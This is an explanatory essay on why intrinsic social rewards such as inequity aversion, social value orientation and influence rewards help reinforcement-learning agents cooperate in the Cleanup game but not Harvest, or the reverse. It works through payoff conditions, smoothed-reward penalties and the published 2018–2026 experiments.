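# Why social rewards help reinforcement learners cooperate in some dilemmas and not in others

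## The two games, the learners and the added rewards

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and shifts its behaviour towards actions that brought more reward than expected. When several agents learn in one environment, each from its own reward, they often use up a renewable resource they share, or each leaves the work everyone needs to the others. Researchers have studied this failure in small video games and have tried to fix it by adding a term to each agent's reward that depends on what the other agents earn or do.

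Since 2018, the usual test beds have been two games, Harvest and Cleanup. In Harvest, agents must hold back from eating apples too fast. In Cleanup, some agents must leave the orchard and clean a river before any apples grow. The same added reward, given to the same kind of learner, can get a failing group to cooperate in one game and have almost no effect in the other.

Social rewards have helped learners in Cleanup as well as in Harvest. A penalty for earning more than others did best in Cleanup, while a penalty for earning less than others did best in Harvest. Strong altruism raised output in both games, and so did a bonus for influencing other agents. Parts of this pattern are in dispute because experiments from 2026 contradict them.

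### What makes a game a social dilemma

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave a definition for any number of players. An agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into a choice of action, and the experimenter sorts policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Write $C(k)$ for the average payoff to an agent that cooperates while $k$ of the other agents cooperate, and $D(k)$ for the payoff to an agent that defects in the same company. With $N$ agents, the game is a sequential social dilemma if all of the following hold:

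- $C(N-1) > D(0)$: everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting.
- $C(N-1) > C(0)$: everyone cooperating beats being the lone cooperator whom the rest exploit.
- $D(k) > C(k)$ when $k$ is small (fear), when $k$ is large (greed), or both.

Fear means that defecting is the safer choice among defectors, and greed means that defecting brings the highest reward among cooperators. (The printed conditions count cooperators in two different ways, but they agree with the paper's two-player examples if only the other players are counted.) The dilemmas are called "sequential" because an agent has to learn to cooperate through hundreds of moves, whereas cooperating in a textbook game such as the prisoner's dilemma is a single move.

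A Schelling diagram plots $C(k)$ and $D(k)$ as two lines against $k$. The table below lists their values for two invented games with five agents.

| Other agents cooperating | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A: payoff if you cooperate | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 |
| Game A: payoff if you defect | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Game B: payoff if you cooperate | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Game B: payoff if you defect | 0 | 3 | 8 | 13 | 16 |

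Comparing a game's two payoffs within a column of the table shows which choice earns more. Game A has fear without greed, since defecting earns more when at most two others cooperate and cooperating earns more when three or four do. Universal cooperation is stable because a player who switched to defecting would earn 11 instead of 15, but universal defection is also stable because a player who switched to cooperating would earn 1 instead of 4. Game B has greed without fear. A lone cooperator earns slightly more than it would by defecting, but once two others cooperate, defecting earns more. The group settles at two cooperators earning 4 each and three defectors earning 8 each, for a total of 32, whereas five cooperators would have earned a total of 50.

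Nobody can work out these lines by hand for a game played on a map, so researchers train the policies and measure the payoffs. Hughes and colleagues forced cooperation in Harvest by stopping some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup they forced defection by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the remaining agents a small group reward. Both games met the conditions. In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the games to run faster and redrew the diagrams, using cooperators trained on a shared reward and defectors trained on their own individual rewards. Their open-map Harvest looks like game A, and a single defector hurts everyone badly because it strips patches that never recover. Their Cleanup looks more like game B, except that apples grow only when there are at least three cooperators.

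The check is still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) ran it on language-model agents prompted to play either a cooperating or a self-interested role. But a Schelling diagram depends on the policies used to draw it as well as on the game, so "Harvest is a fear game" holds for particular cooperators and defectors and might not hold for others.

A dilemma is also *intertemporal* if defecting is the best policy over a short enough horizon but does harm later. Harvest fits this definition because eating an apple earns a reward immediately but leaves fewer apples for later. Cleanup fits once apples are growing. At the start of an episode there are none to eat, so for a few steps staying in the orchard and cleaning both earn zero.

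### Harvest

Harvest is a *commons dilemma*, in which each agent gains by taking from a shared resource that overuse destroys, so cooperation means restraint. Perolat, Leibo and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), with fisheries, pastures and irrigation in mind. In the 2018 version, five agents move around a grid, and each sees only a window of 15 by 15 cells. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it eats, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

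Apples regrow only near other apples. At every step, an empty growing spot produces a new apple with a probability that depends on how many apples lie within two moves of it, counting horizontal and vertical moves:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

In an isolated two-by-two block of apples, an agent that eats one and leaves three gets a replacement after about 20 steps on average, as calculated from the regrowth probabilities. If it keeps doing this, the block yields roughly 50 apples in an episode. An agent that eats all four gets 4 apples in a few steps, and no more grow there for the rest of the episode. But any agent that walks past can eat the three apples a patient agent leaves.

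Agents should therefore pick from dense areas and leave the apples that link patches. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) used a variant called HarvestPatch, in which the patches are fully separate. They call the last apple left in a patch an "endangered apple", and the only dilemma is whether to eat it.

### Cleanup

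Cleanup is a *public goods dilemma*, in which each agent gains by leaving others to provide something they all share, so cooperating means contributing. As in the other game, eating an apple gives a reward of 1. The apples grow in an orchard, and their growth depends on a river in another part of the map. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the river and no apples grow. Agents have an extra action that removes waste, but its range is short, so they have to leave the orchard to use it, and the game gives no reward for doing so.

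The learners have to keep cleaning the river. While it stays below saturation, it collects new waste at 0.5 cells per step, or about 500 cells over 1,000 steps. To hold the level steady, they have to clear roughly one cell every two steps.

The exact growth rule needs a correction. Hughes and colleagues print the chance of an apple appearing as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the river's saturation with waste. Taken literally, that makes apples thrive on pollution. Their main text has growth falling in a straight line as waste builds up and stopping at saturation, which is the only reading under which the game is a dilemma. Guo and colleagues give a fuller rule for their own version, which can be rearranged as

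$$P = \alpha \cdot \min\left(\max\left(\frac{\theta_d - w}{\theta_d - \theta_r},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

where $w$ is the polluted share of the river, $\theta_d$ the level at which growth stops, $\theta_r$ the level at which growth reaches its maximum, and $\alpha$ that maximum. This agrees with the verbal description as long as $\theta_d$ is the larger threshold (the paper labels it the lower bound, apparently by mistake). If growth stopped at 40% waste and peaked at none, a river with 20% waste would grow apples at half the top rate. What the 0.125 in the 2018 game should multiply remains unclear.

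A Harvest episode starts with the map full of apples, so an agent that moves at random earns reward from the first steps, whether or not anyone cooperates. Learners in this game have to discover restraint. A Cleanup episode starts with the river just past saturation, and nobody earns anything until somebody has cleaned, which the learners have to discover by chance.

Both games also give every agent a *fining beam*. A hit reduces the reward of the agent that fires by 1 and that of the agent it strikes by 50. Under the 2018 rules, a miss carries no penalty. Firing the beam earns no reward, and each hit removes as much reward as 51 apples provide. The beam can still support cooperation if the fines land on agents that overharvest or shirk and those agents learn to stop.

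### Scoring a group

*Collective return* is the total reward that all agents earn from the game in an episode, with fines subtracted. Hughes and colleagues print a formula that divides this total by the number of steps, while later papers mostly report the plain total. Maps and group sizes also differ, so raw totals from different papers are not comparable.

*Equality* is one minus the Gini coefficient, the standard index of income inequality. For returns $R^1,\dots,R^N$,

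$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}.$$

The index is 1 when all agents earn the same amount. When one agent takes everything, it is 0.2 in a group of five and approaches 0 only in large groups. The index is meaningless when fines push total earnings to zero or below, which happens in these games.

*Sustainability* is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. In a 1,000-step Harvest episode, a group that collects rewards steadily throughout scores about 500, while a group that quickly strips the map scores close to 0. In Cleanup, researchers also count the cells of waste that agents remove.

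A high collective return does not always mean that the agents cooperated. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) found Harvest runs with a very high collective return in which one agent had failed to learn to pick apples. This made it easier for the other four to harvest sustainably. The researchers discarded those runs, but anyone looking only at the collective return would have counted them as cooperation.

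### Why selfish learners fail

The agents in these experiments are mostly *independent* learners. Each has its own neural network and learns from its own reward, and treats the other agents as part of the scenery, although this part of the scenery keeps changing because the others are learning too. The network outputs a probability for each available action (moving, turning, firing a beam). Training uses a *policy gradient*: after the agent takes action $a_t$ on seeing $o_t$, the algorithm changes the network's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

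$$A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t), \qquad A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i u_{t+i} + \gamma^k V(o_{t+k}) - V(o_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $u$ is the reward at each step, and $V$ is the agent's running estimate of how much reward to expect from a given situation. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went over the next $k$ steps than $V$ predicted. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.99, a common setting, an apple 200 steps away counts for about 0.13 of an apple now.

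This update does not identify which earlier action caused a later reward. The algorithm solves that problem, called *credit assignment*, only statistically, by averaging over many episodes. Hughes and colleagues name credit assignment as one of two obstacles to cooperation in intertemporal dilemmas. The other is collective action. The agents have to arrive at compatible policies together, since one agent's restraint or labour may achieve little alone.

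In Harvest, eating a nearby apple always brings an immediate reward of 1. Leaving it brings a possible reward dozens or hundreds of steps later, which another agent may well collect. The update therefore favours eating, and the agents do worse as they get more skilful. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) shows the collective reward of independent learners in Harvest rising sharply early in training, then declining to a much lower level, with hardly any apples left on the map at the end of an episode. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* by Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), seven selfish agents ate their apples at step 46 of 1,000 on average and ended with a combined 211 points.

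Cleanup is hard to learn for a different reason. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples it produces appear in another part of the map, where the free-riders are. The signal that might teach an agent to clean is delayed and weak, and early in training there are few apples to learn from. The selfish populations of McKee and colleagues ended with a mean collective return of about −10 in Cleanup, and those of Guo and colleagues ended at 0. Mohamed and colleagues report a higher figure, 248, with a 95% interval of ±198, so their selfish agents cleaned a little in at least some runs.

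In HarvestPatch, by contrast, the same selfish populations of McKee and colleagues still collected about 588. Selfish groups miss out on much of the possible reward in Harvest and can miss out on nearly all of it in Cleanup. An added reward therefore serves a different purpose in each game, and a percentage improvement over the selfish baseline makes little sense in a game where that baseline is zero.

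In both games, McKee and colleagues saw selfish agents get negative returns at the start of training because they fired the fining beam constantly. The agents soon stopped, since firing lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and brings it nothing in return. Stopping removes a source of loss, but it also leaves no way to discourage an agent that overharvests or never cleans.

### The added rewards, and what it means for one to carry over

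*Extrinsic reward* is everything an agent receives from the game itself, including the 1 for an apple and the penalties from the beam. An *intrinsic social reward* is a term that the experimenter adds to an agent's own reward, based on other agents' rewards or actions. The agent trains on both together, so $u$ in the update above includes the added term. Collective return counts only extrinsic reward, so a group can raise its score only by getting more reward from the game.

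One obvious option is to give every agent the whole group's reward. This removes the conflict of interest, but Guo and colleagues point out that it also weakens the link between what an agent does and what it receives, so credit assignment gets harder and an agent can benefit from the others' efforts without contributing. Most work on the two games uses more selective rewards, which fall into three families.

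Hughes and colleagues adapted *inequity aversion* from behavioural economics. It reduces an agent's reward when the agent earns more than others (the guilt penalty) or less than others (the envy penalty). "Guilt" and "envy" are only names for these calculations and imply nothing about feelings. McKee and colleagues took *social value orientation* (SVO) from social psychology. It gives an agent a target for how reward should be divided between itself and the rest, and penalises departures from that target. The target is an angle from 0° (selfish) through 45° (even) to 90° (purely altruistic). The *influence reward* of Jaques and colleagues rewards an agent for actions that change what other agents do, regardless of what those agents earn.

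A reward *carries over* from one game to another if the same kind of reward also raises cooperation among agents trained from scratch in the second game. Its strength may differ between games. McKee and colleagues, for example, tuned the weight on SVO separately and settled on 0.2 for HarvestPatch and 0.1 for Cleanup. This makes the test lenient, because experimenters can search for a setting that works in each game. Even so, neither of the 2018 inequity penalties carried over well. The guilt penalty, which was very effective in Cleanup, brought only a small gain in Harvest. The envy penalty did much more for Harvest but did not help in Cleanup.

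## First explanation: guilt prompts contribution, envy enforces restraint

Hughes and colleagues attribute this split to the reward an agent receives at the moment it helps or harms the group. They argue that an added reward makes credit assignment easier if it makes the agent feel part of the later loss from selfish behaviour as soon as it acts. They call this an "early warning system". An agent that loses reward while it strips a patch does not need to work out that it caused the shortage of apples 300 steps later.

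Guilt and envy both make a defector lose reward sooner, but in different ways. Guilt reduces an agent's own reward as it pulls ahead of the others. Envy reduces the reward of the agents left behind, who can shrink that loss by hitting the leader with the fining beam, which lowers the leader's reward. Each hit also takes 1 from the reward of the agent that fires, but unlike a selfish agent, an envious one gets a smaller envy penalty in return.

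Hughes and colleagues think guilt and envy also ease the collective action problem. Guilt reduces what an agent gains by defecting, and so do the fines that envious agents impose. That would matter even for an agent that had solved credit assignment and knew exactly how much reward defection brings.

### From a one-shot formula to a running comparison

The penalties come from a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. They wanted to explain why, in laboratory experiments, the same people will pay to raise a stranger's income in one setting and to lower it in another. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2023), a review of this research, illustrates the puzzle with two experiments. In the dictator experiment, one person divides a sum of money with a passive stranger, and many people give some of it away. In the ultimatum experiment, the stranger can refuse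 the offer, which leaves both with nothing, and many people refuse uneven offers. A dislike of unequal outcomes can explain both the gifts and the refusals, which neither altruism nor spite can do alone.

For $N$ players with payoffs $r_1,\dots,r_N$, Fehr and Schmidt gave player $i$ the utility

$$U_i = r_i - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i,$$

where

$$\text{behind}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j>r_i}(r_j-r_i), \qquad \text{ahead}_i = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j:\,r_j<r_i}(r_i-r_j).$$

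The weight $\alpha_i$ is the strength of envy, and the sum it multiplies adds up how far the player is behind each person who earned more. The weight $\beta_i$ is the strength of guilt, and its sum adds up how far the player is ahead of each person who earned less. Dividing by $N-1$ turns both sums into averages over the other players.

This formula needs a single payoff per player. In Harvest and Cleanup, reward arrives one apple at a time, and a step-by-step comparison would put an agent ahead on the step when it ate and level again on the next. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare *smoothed rewards*. Each agent has a running sum that decays a little at every step and grows when the agent earns something:

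$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\lambda$ is a number below 1 that the experimenter picks. The reward that agent $i$ trains on is then

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \alpha_i\,\text{behind}_i^t - \beta_i\,\text{ahead}_i^t,$$

where both averages now compare the smoothed rewards $e^t$ instead of the payoffs.

In the published version of this equation, both smoothed rewards in the guilt term mistakenly carry the index $j$, but one of them should belong to agent $i$. Mohamed and colleagues print the correct indices. The smoothed reward has become standard, and *Fairness over Equality* (2026), which studies dilemmas where the players' situations differ, defines it the same way.

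The value of $\lambda$ determines how long an apple counts, but Hughes and colleagues do not give one. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) used 0.95 in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, where they trained guilty agents to compare with their own method. With that value and a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the running sum keeps about 94% of its value from one step to the next, so an apple's contribution halves in about 11 steps. The calculations below assume these values of $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ for the 2018 experiments unless stated otherwise.

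Suppose that at some moment in Cleanup one agent is at the river with a smoothed reward of 0, while the other four are in the orchard with 10 each. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05. If the cleaner is envious, it loses

$$\frac{5}{4}\times(10+10+10+10) = 50,$$

and if the eaters are guilty, each of them loses

$$\frac{0.05}{4}\times 10 = 0.125.$$

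The eaters have equal rewards, so they feel guilt only about the cleaner. On this one step, the cleaner loses as much as it would from a hit by the fining beam, while each eater loses the equivalent of an eighth of an apple. Both losses recur at every step while the gap lasts. In this example, the large penalty falls on the only agent helping the group.

### The 2018 experiments

Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a policy-gradient method. During training, 24 copies of each agent played at the same time in separate copies of the game. They compared selfish groups with groups in which some or all agents had one of the penalties. They also let agents observe every player's smoothed reward at each step. If the selfish groups lacked this information, that could explain some of their shortfall, but it would not affect the comparison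 between guilt and envy.

In Cleanup, when all five agents in a group were guilty, two of them consistently cleaned large amounts of waste and the group earned a large collective return. Envious agents cooperated no more than selfish ones.

In Harvest, five guilty agents did slightly better than selfish agents on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envy improved all three by much more, and one envious agent among the five was enough. In both games, guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it.

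The paper reports one pair of weights as the best from a sweep and does not break the sweep down by game. Guilt's weak effect in Harvest might therefore be due to its weight of 0.05, and a stronger penalty might have done more.

The most direct evidence for the timing claim comes from a test in which the researchers delayed the penalty. Delayed guilt no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and delayed envy no longer raised the number of apples the group ate in Harvest. So a dislike of inequality helps only if the penalty the agent trains on arrives close to the act.

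The test shows less about envy than about guilt. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the envy signal must coincide with overharvesting for effective policing to arise. But a delay also separates the envious agent's own shots from the relief they bring, so the agent may never learn to fire. Either problem would remove the benefit, but a count of shots in the delayed condition would distinguish the two.

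Timing also cannot be the whole explanation. In Harvest, guilt reduces the reward of an agent that is ahead on the same step that it eats another apple, yet guilt had little effect there.

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion resolves intertemporal social dilemmas*, an earlier version of the same paper, also tested the penalties in three tiny games without any shared resource. Two agents sit in separate rooms and can affect each other only by pressing a button:

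- In *Dictate apples*, all the apples start in one agent's room, and its button sends whatever it has not yet eaten to the other room.
- In *Give apples*, the agent with the button starts with twice as many apples as the other, and pressing it creates extra apples in the other room at no cost.
- In *Take apples*, the poorer agent has the button, and pressing it destroys the richer agent's remaining apples.

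Selfish agents had no reason to press any of these buttons. Guilty agents pressed significantly more often in the two games where the button helps the other agent, including the one where pressing could only reduce their own apples. Envious agents pressed the button that destroys apples, although they gained none by doing so. In isolation, then, the guilt penalty leads agents to give and the envy penalty leads them to level down, which is useful to know for the larger games.

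### Why guilt suits cleaning and fines suit harvesting

Hughes and colleagues describe guilt in Cleanup as an unambiguous signal. An eater that is ahead of the others can reduce its guilt by cleaning, which makes apples grow for the agents that are behind. They expect agents to discover this quickly by trial and error.

The smoothed reward complicates this slightly. An agent's lead also shrinks if it just stops eating, by half in about 11 steps, even if it never goes near the river. Cleaning also raises what the others earn, but only once new apples have grown. Both reduce the guilt penalty, but only cleaning helps the group. If the penalty is strong enough, agents can end up doing nothing, as Mohamed and colleagues found in 2026 when their agents stopped eating in Cleanup.

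In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues consider guilt a noisy guide because it depends on the quickly changing arrangement of apples around each agent. The guilt term includes the gap between agents but not where their apples came from, so the last apple in a dying patch and an apple from a thick cluster both add 1 to the running sum. An agent in a rich area gets ahead and incurs a guilt penalty without doing any harm, while an agent that destroys a sparse patch incurs none if it is behind the others. If all five agents strip the map at the same rate, they stay level and none of them is penalized.

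Fines are better suited to Harvest. Put the earlier numbers into that game, with one envious agent at 0 and four others at 10. If the envious agent hits one of them, its own smoothed reward drops to −1 and the target's drops to −40. The envious agent is now behind three agents by 11 each, so its penalty is

$$\frac{5}{4}\times 33 = 41.25$$

instead of 50. It has paid 1 to save 8.75, and it gains on the very step when it fires. The relief also lasts. A target that goes on eating at its old rate needs about 26 steps to get ahead of the envious agent again. Meanwhile the target has lost 50 at the moment when it was taking apples, and its own policy gradient makes whatever it was doing less likely. Restraint in Harvest means doing less of something, and a penalty that discourages an action is enough to teach it.

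Fines cannot teach an agent to clean. An agent that gets hit while eating in the orchard learns to avoid eating there, to stay out of range, or to keep away from the agent with the beam. Clearing waste from the river is one option among many, and the fine does not steer the agent toward it. Hughes and colleagues grant that punishment may help agents explore new policies, but point out that it does not make cleaning more attractive.

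Judging by the arithmetic, envy may also discourage contribution in Cleanup, a problem they do not mention. An envious cleaner loses reward because the others eat the apples it has made possible. It can end that loss without firing at them if it stops cleaning. The river then fills up, the apples stop growing, everyone's smoothed reward decays towards zero, and the gap closes. In both games, envy would narrow the gap by lowering the rewards of those who have more. This supports restraint in Harvest, where agents that eat less leave more to regrow, but in Cleanup it would return the river to the saturated state in which the episode started.

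### What the agents learn first

The Fehr–Schmidt formula also points to a different kind of reason for the split, which concerns the order in which agents learn things.

Suppose that a cooperating agent earns $C$, a defecting agent earns $D > C$, and one agent's choice does not change what the others earn. Let $s$ be the share of the other agents that cooperate. An agent that defects is ahead of exactly these, by $D - C$ each, so with the guilt penalty alone it ends up with

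$$D - \beta s\,(D - C).$$

An agent that cooperates earns $C$ and is ahead of nobody. Cooperation is therefore the better choice when $\beta s\,(D - C) > D - C$, which reduces to

$$s > \frac{1}{\beta}.$$

A guilt weight of 2, for example, makes cooperation worthwhile only if more than half of the others already cooperate. Below that point, the guilt is too small to offset the gain from defecting. Guilt can therefore preserve cooperation among agents that have it, but it cannot start cooperation among defectors.

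The behaviour that agents learn first therefore matters. In Cleanup, nobody can benefit from free-riding until somebody has cleaned, so some cleaning must happen before agents can learn to free-ride. Guilt can then help maintain a habit that the agents already have. In Harvest, the map starts full and the agents learn greedy eating at once. By the time restraint would help them, hardly any agents practise it, so the share $s$ is near zero and guilt has no effect. Envy doesn't require a cooperative majority, because an envious agent finds firing worthwhile when even one other agent is ahead of it.

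Taken literally, the condition rules out the result it is supposed to explain. With $\beta = 0.05$, the share of cooperators would have to exceed 20, but a share cannot exceed 1.

Smoothing closes much of this gap. An agent that earns a steady $r$ per step has a running sum that settles at $r/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, the level at which decay removes as much as the agent adds. A steady difference in earnings between two agents grows by the same factor before it enters the penalty. In effect, the guilt weight becomes

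$$\beta_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{\beta}{1-\gamma\lambda},$$

and the result depends heavily on $\lambda$. The table takes $\gamma = 0.99$ and a guilt weight of 0.05 in a group of five. Every value of $\lambda$ in it is an assumption.

| Assumed $\lambda$ | Multiplier | Effective guilt weight | Cooperators needed among the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 17 | 0.84 | impossible |
| 0.975 | 29 | 1.4 | 3 |
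| 0.99 | 50 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 1 |

(The multiplier is slightly smaller if one also discounts the penalties that an apple brings on later steps. In the earlier version of their paper, Hughes and colleagues print a different formula, which multiplies the running sum by the current step's reward. That would make the multiplier much smaller for agents that eat only now and then.)

The argument therefore works for some values of $\lambda$, which Hughes and colleagues did not report, but fails for the value of 0.95 that Yang and colleagues chose. As a rough test of the argument, we can use Yang and colleagues' experiment, which trained pairs of agents on small Cleanup maps, with five runs per method, a guilt weight of 0.05 and no envy. At $\lambda = 0.95$ the multiplier stays below 20 for any discount factor below 1, so the effective guilt weight stays below 1 and free-riding should remain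 the better choice even if the partner always cleans. Yang and colleagues report that the guilty agents found reward but then behaved competitively. They earned significantly less than agents that had learned to give each other rewards, where one agent came to clean and the other to eat. This result is consistent with the threshold, although two agents on a tiny map differ greatly from the original setup.

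Guilt can still matter below the threshold. In the five-agent game with $\lambda = 0.95$, suppose one agent eats an apple every ten steps while the other four clean and earn nothing. The eater earns 0.1 per step and loses about 0.084 to guilt, so it gets only 16% of what a selfish agent would get from free-riding. Hughes and colleagues note that agents have to learn defection by exploring and are bad at it at first. Because guilt removes most of the gain, a cooperating agent that tries free-riding clumsily may do worse than if it had kept cleaning. This claim is weaker than the inequality but probably more realistic for learners that never compare two finished strategies.

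Even so, the condition does not fit well with the outcome in Cleanup, where two agents did most of the cleaning. Each had only one other committed cleaner beside it, so by the inequality, an effective guilt weight above 4 would be needed to stop it from quitting. The mismatch more likely comes from the assumption that one agent's choice does not affect the group's earnings. When only two agents keep the river open, either of them would ruin its own future apple supply by leaving, so the incentive to free-ride is much weaker than $D - C$ suggests.

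### Exploitation, waste and aim

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and they list the need for a uniformly guilty group among the limits of their method. This also follows from the formula, which applies guilt only to agents that are ahead. If selfish agents take most of the apples, the guilty ones are seldom ahead of anyone, so their penalty is close to zero and they train on almost the same reward as a selfish agent. Guilt also adds no penalty when others live off an agent's cleaning, so it gives the agent no added reason to resist.

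A similar gap exists at the start of training in Cleanup. While nobody earns anything, smoothed rewards and guilt are all zero, so the penalty cannot prompt the first cleaning. Guilt affects learning only after one agent clears enough waste by accident and another gets ahead by eating the apples that follow.

Envy avoids exploitation but wastes reward on punishment. In the 2018 Harvest experiments, the envious groups ate far more apples than the selfish ones but lost a huge amount of reward to fines, since ten hits cancel the value of 510 apples. Hughes and colleagues call this form of cooperation grossly inefficient and compare it to laboratory experiments with people, in which punishment can also use up much of the gain from cooperation. In the 2026 experiments of Mohamed and colleagues, agents averse to inequality fired at one another in Harvest until their average total reward was far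 below zero. Envy in Harvest therefore does more for the apple stock than for the agents' earnings, so whether it works depends partly on the measure.

The claim that the fines hit defectors has the least support in this account. An envious agent has a reason to fire at anyone ahead of it, but being ahead is a poor sign of overharvesting, since the leader may have picked carefully from dense clusters all along. Hughes and colleagues refer to a video as evidence that a single envious agent punishes defectors. Their measures for Harvest (collective return, apples eaten, sustainability) do not record whom the beam hit or what that agent had just done.

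Fines could protect the apples without any such aim. If agents get ahead by eating and are hit when they are ahead, they may learn to eat less everywhere, which would preserve the sparse patches along with the rest. An agent that spends its time firing also isn't eating, which leaves four harvesters instead of five. Jaques and colleagues saw how much that alone can do in the Harvest runs they discarded because one agent had never learned to pick apples. If an envious agent kept firing when its penalty came late, it would still be out of the harvest, so the delay test would be some evidence against a pure headcount effect. But the test leaves unclear whether the agent kept firing. Researchers could settle the matter by logging, for each hit, how many apples surrounded the last one the target ate, or by making one agent fire at random and checking whether the patches survive.

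### The weights beside human behaviour

Hughes and colleagues present the penalties as simplified models of human envy and guilt. Fehr and Schmidt held that people mind falling behind more than getting ahead. Hughes and colleagues find some support for this but describe the overall evidence as mixed. The envy weight in their agents is 100 times the guilt weight, which is an extreme form of the same ordering.

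The two laboratory experiments described earlier allow a rough comparison between people and the agents. A dictator who keeps a share $x$ of the money, where $x$ is at least half, has the utility $x - \beta(2x - 1)$. This rises with $x$ as long as $\beta$ is below 0.5, so a person with the agents' guilt weight of 0.05 would keep everything. According to Fehr and Charness, dictators give away about 20% on average. If everyone followed the formula exactly, anyone who gave money would give half, so an average of 20% would mean that two people in five have a guilt weight above 0.5. Real people often give amounts in between, which the formula cannot produce, but by this estimate a good part of the population has a guilt weight at least ten times the agents'.

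For envy, the difference is in the opposite direction. A person offered a share $s$ below half does better to refuse it when $s < \alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. With an envy weight of 5, this means refusing any offer under about 45%. Fehr and Charness put responders' average share at roughly 40%, and accepting a 40% offer requires an envy weight of 2 or less.

Smoothing changes the comparison because it multiplies both weights. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the effective guilt weight is 0.84, which is well within the human range and would make a person split the money evenly. The effective envy weight is about 84. These figures are only loosely comparable with the human ones, because people make these choices once and the agents make theirs at every step. Still, the guilt that sustained cleaning in 2018 may have been roughly as strong as human guilt, while the envy that protected the apples was many times stronger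 than these experiments suggest for people.

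## Second explanation: some dilemmas need agents to take different roles

In the guilty groups that Hughes and colleagues trained on Cleanup, all five agents had the same penalty, yet two of them did most of the cleaning, and nothing in the reward determined which two. Cleanup requires some agents to be at the river while others are in the orchard. In Harvest, every agent can follow the same rule, such as never eating the last apple in a patch. A reward that gives all agents the same motive might therefore be enough in Harvest, but in Cleanup the agents also have to divide the work.

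The main evidence for this idea comes from McKee and colleagues, who compared populations of agents with identical SVO targets to populations with mixed ones. They built on interdependence theory, a branch of social psychology. It holds that people don't act on a game's payoffs as they stand, but first adjust them according to how much they care about the other players. Two invented games for two players illustrate why the mix of motives could matter:

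| | Both cooperate | One cooperates | Neither cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| River game | 0 each | cleaner 0, eater 10 | 0 each |
| Orchard game | 6 each | restrained player 1, greedy player 8 | 2 each |

In the river game, one player has to clean the river so food can grow while the other stays in the orchard to eat it. Two selfish players both stay in the orchard, and two pure altruists, who care only about the other's payoff, both go to the river, so either pair gets nothing. A selfish player and an altruist get 10 between them. In the orchard game, two altruists both hold back and get 12 in total, and replacing one with a selfish player lowers the total to 9. So mixed motives should help in Cleanup and hurt in Harvest.

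### The reward angle

SVO describes a division of reward as a direction. Plot an agent's own reward on the horizontal axis and the average reward of the others on the vertical axis. The line from the origin to that point makes an angle with the horizontal, which McKee and colleagues call the *reward angle*:

$$\theta(\vec R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad \bar r_{-i} = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j.$$

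At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it has as much as the others have on average, and at 90° it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ and trains on

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(\vec R)\right|,$$

where the weight $w$ sets how much a departure from the target costs. The rewards inside the angle are smoothed, as in the inequity penalties, while the $r_i$ in front is the reward of the current step.

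Suppose an agent has a smoothed reward of 2, the others have 8 on average, and the target is 45°. The reward angle is $\arctan(8/2)$, or about 76°, which is 31° above the target. With a weight of 0.1, the penalty is 3.1 per step if the formula measures angles in degrees and 0.054 if it measures them in radians. The paper doesn't state the unit, but radians seem more likely because a penalty of 3.1 on every step would far outweigh the reward of 1 for an apple. In radians, the agent would have to eat an apple every 18 or 19 steps to offset the penalty.

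### What follows from the formula

McKee and colleagues note that the angle doesn't depend on the size of the rewards. The consequences below are inferences from the formula, not the researchers' findings.

Agents can meet a 45° target by earning equally little. If five agents strip the map at the same speed, or all stay in the orchard while the river clogs up, their rewards stay equal and they incur no penalty, provided each has earned something. Like guilt and envy, the target gives an agent a reason to correct an unequal division but no direct reason to increase the total.

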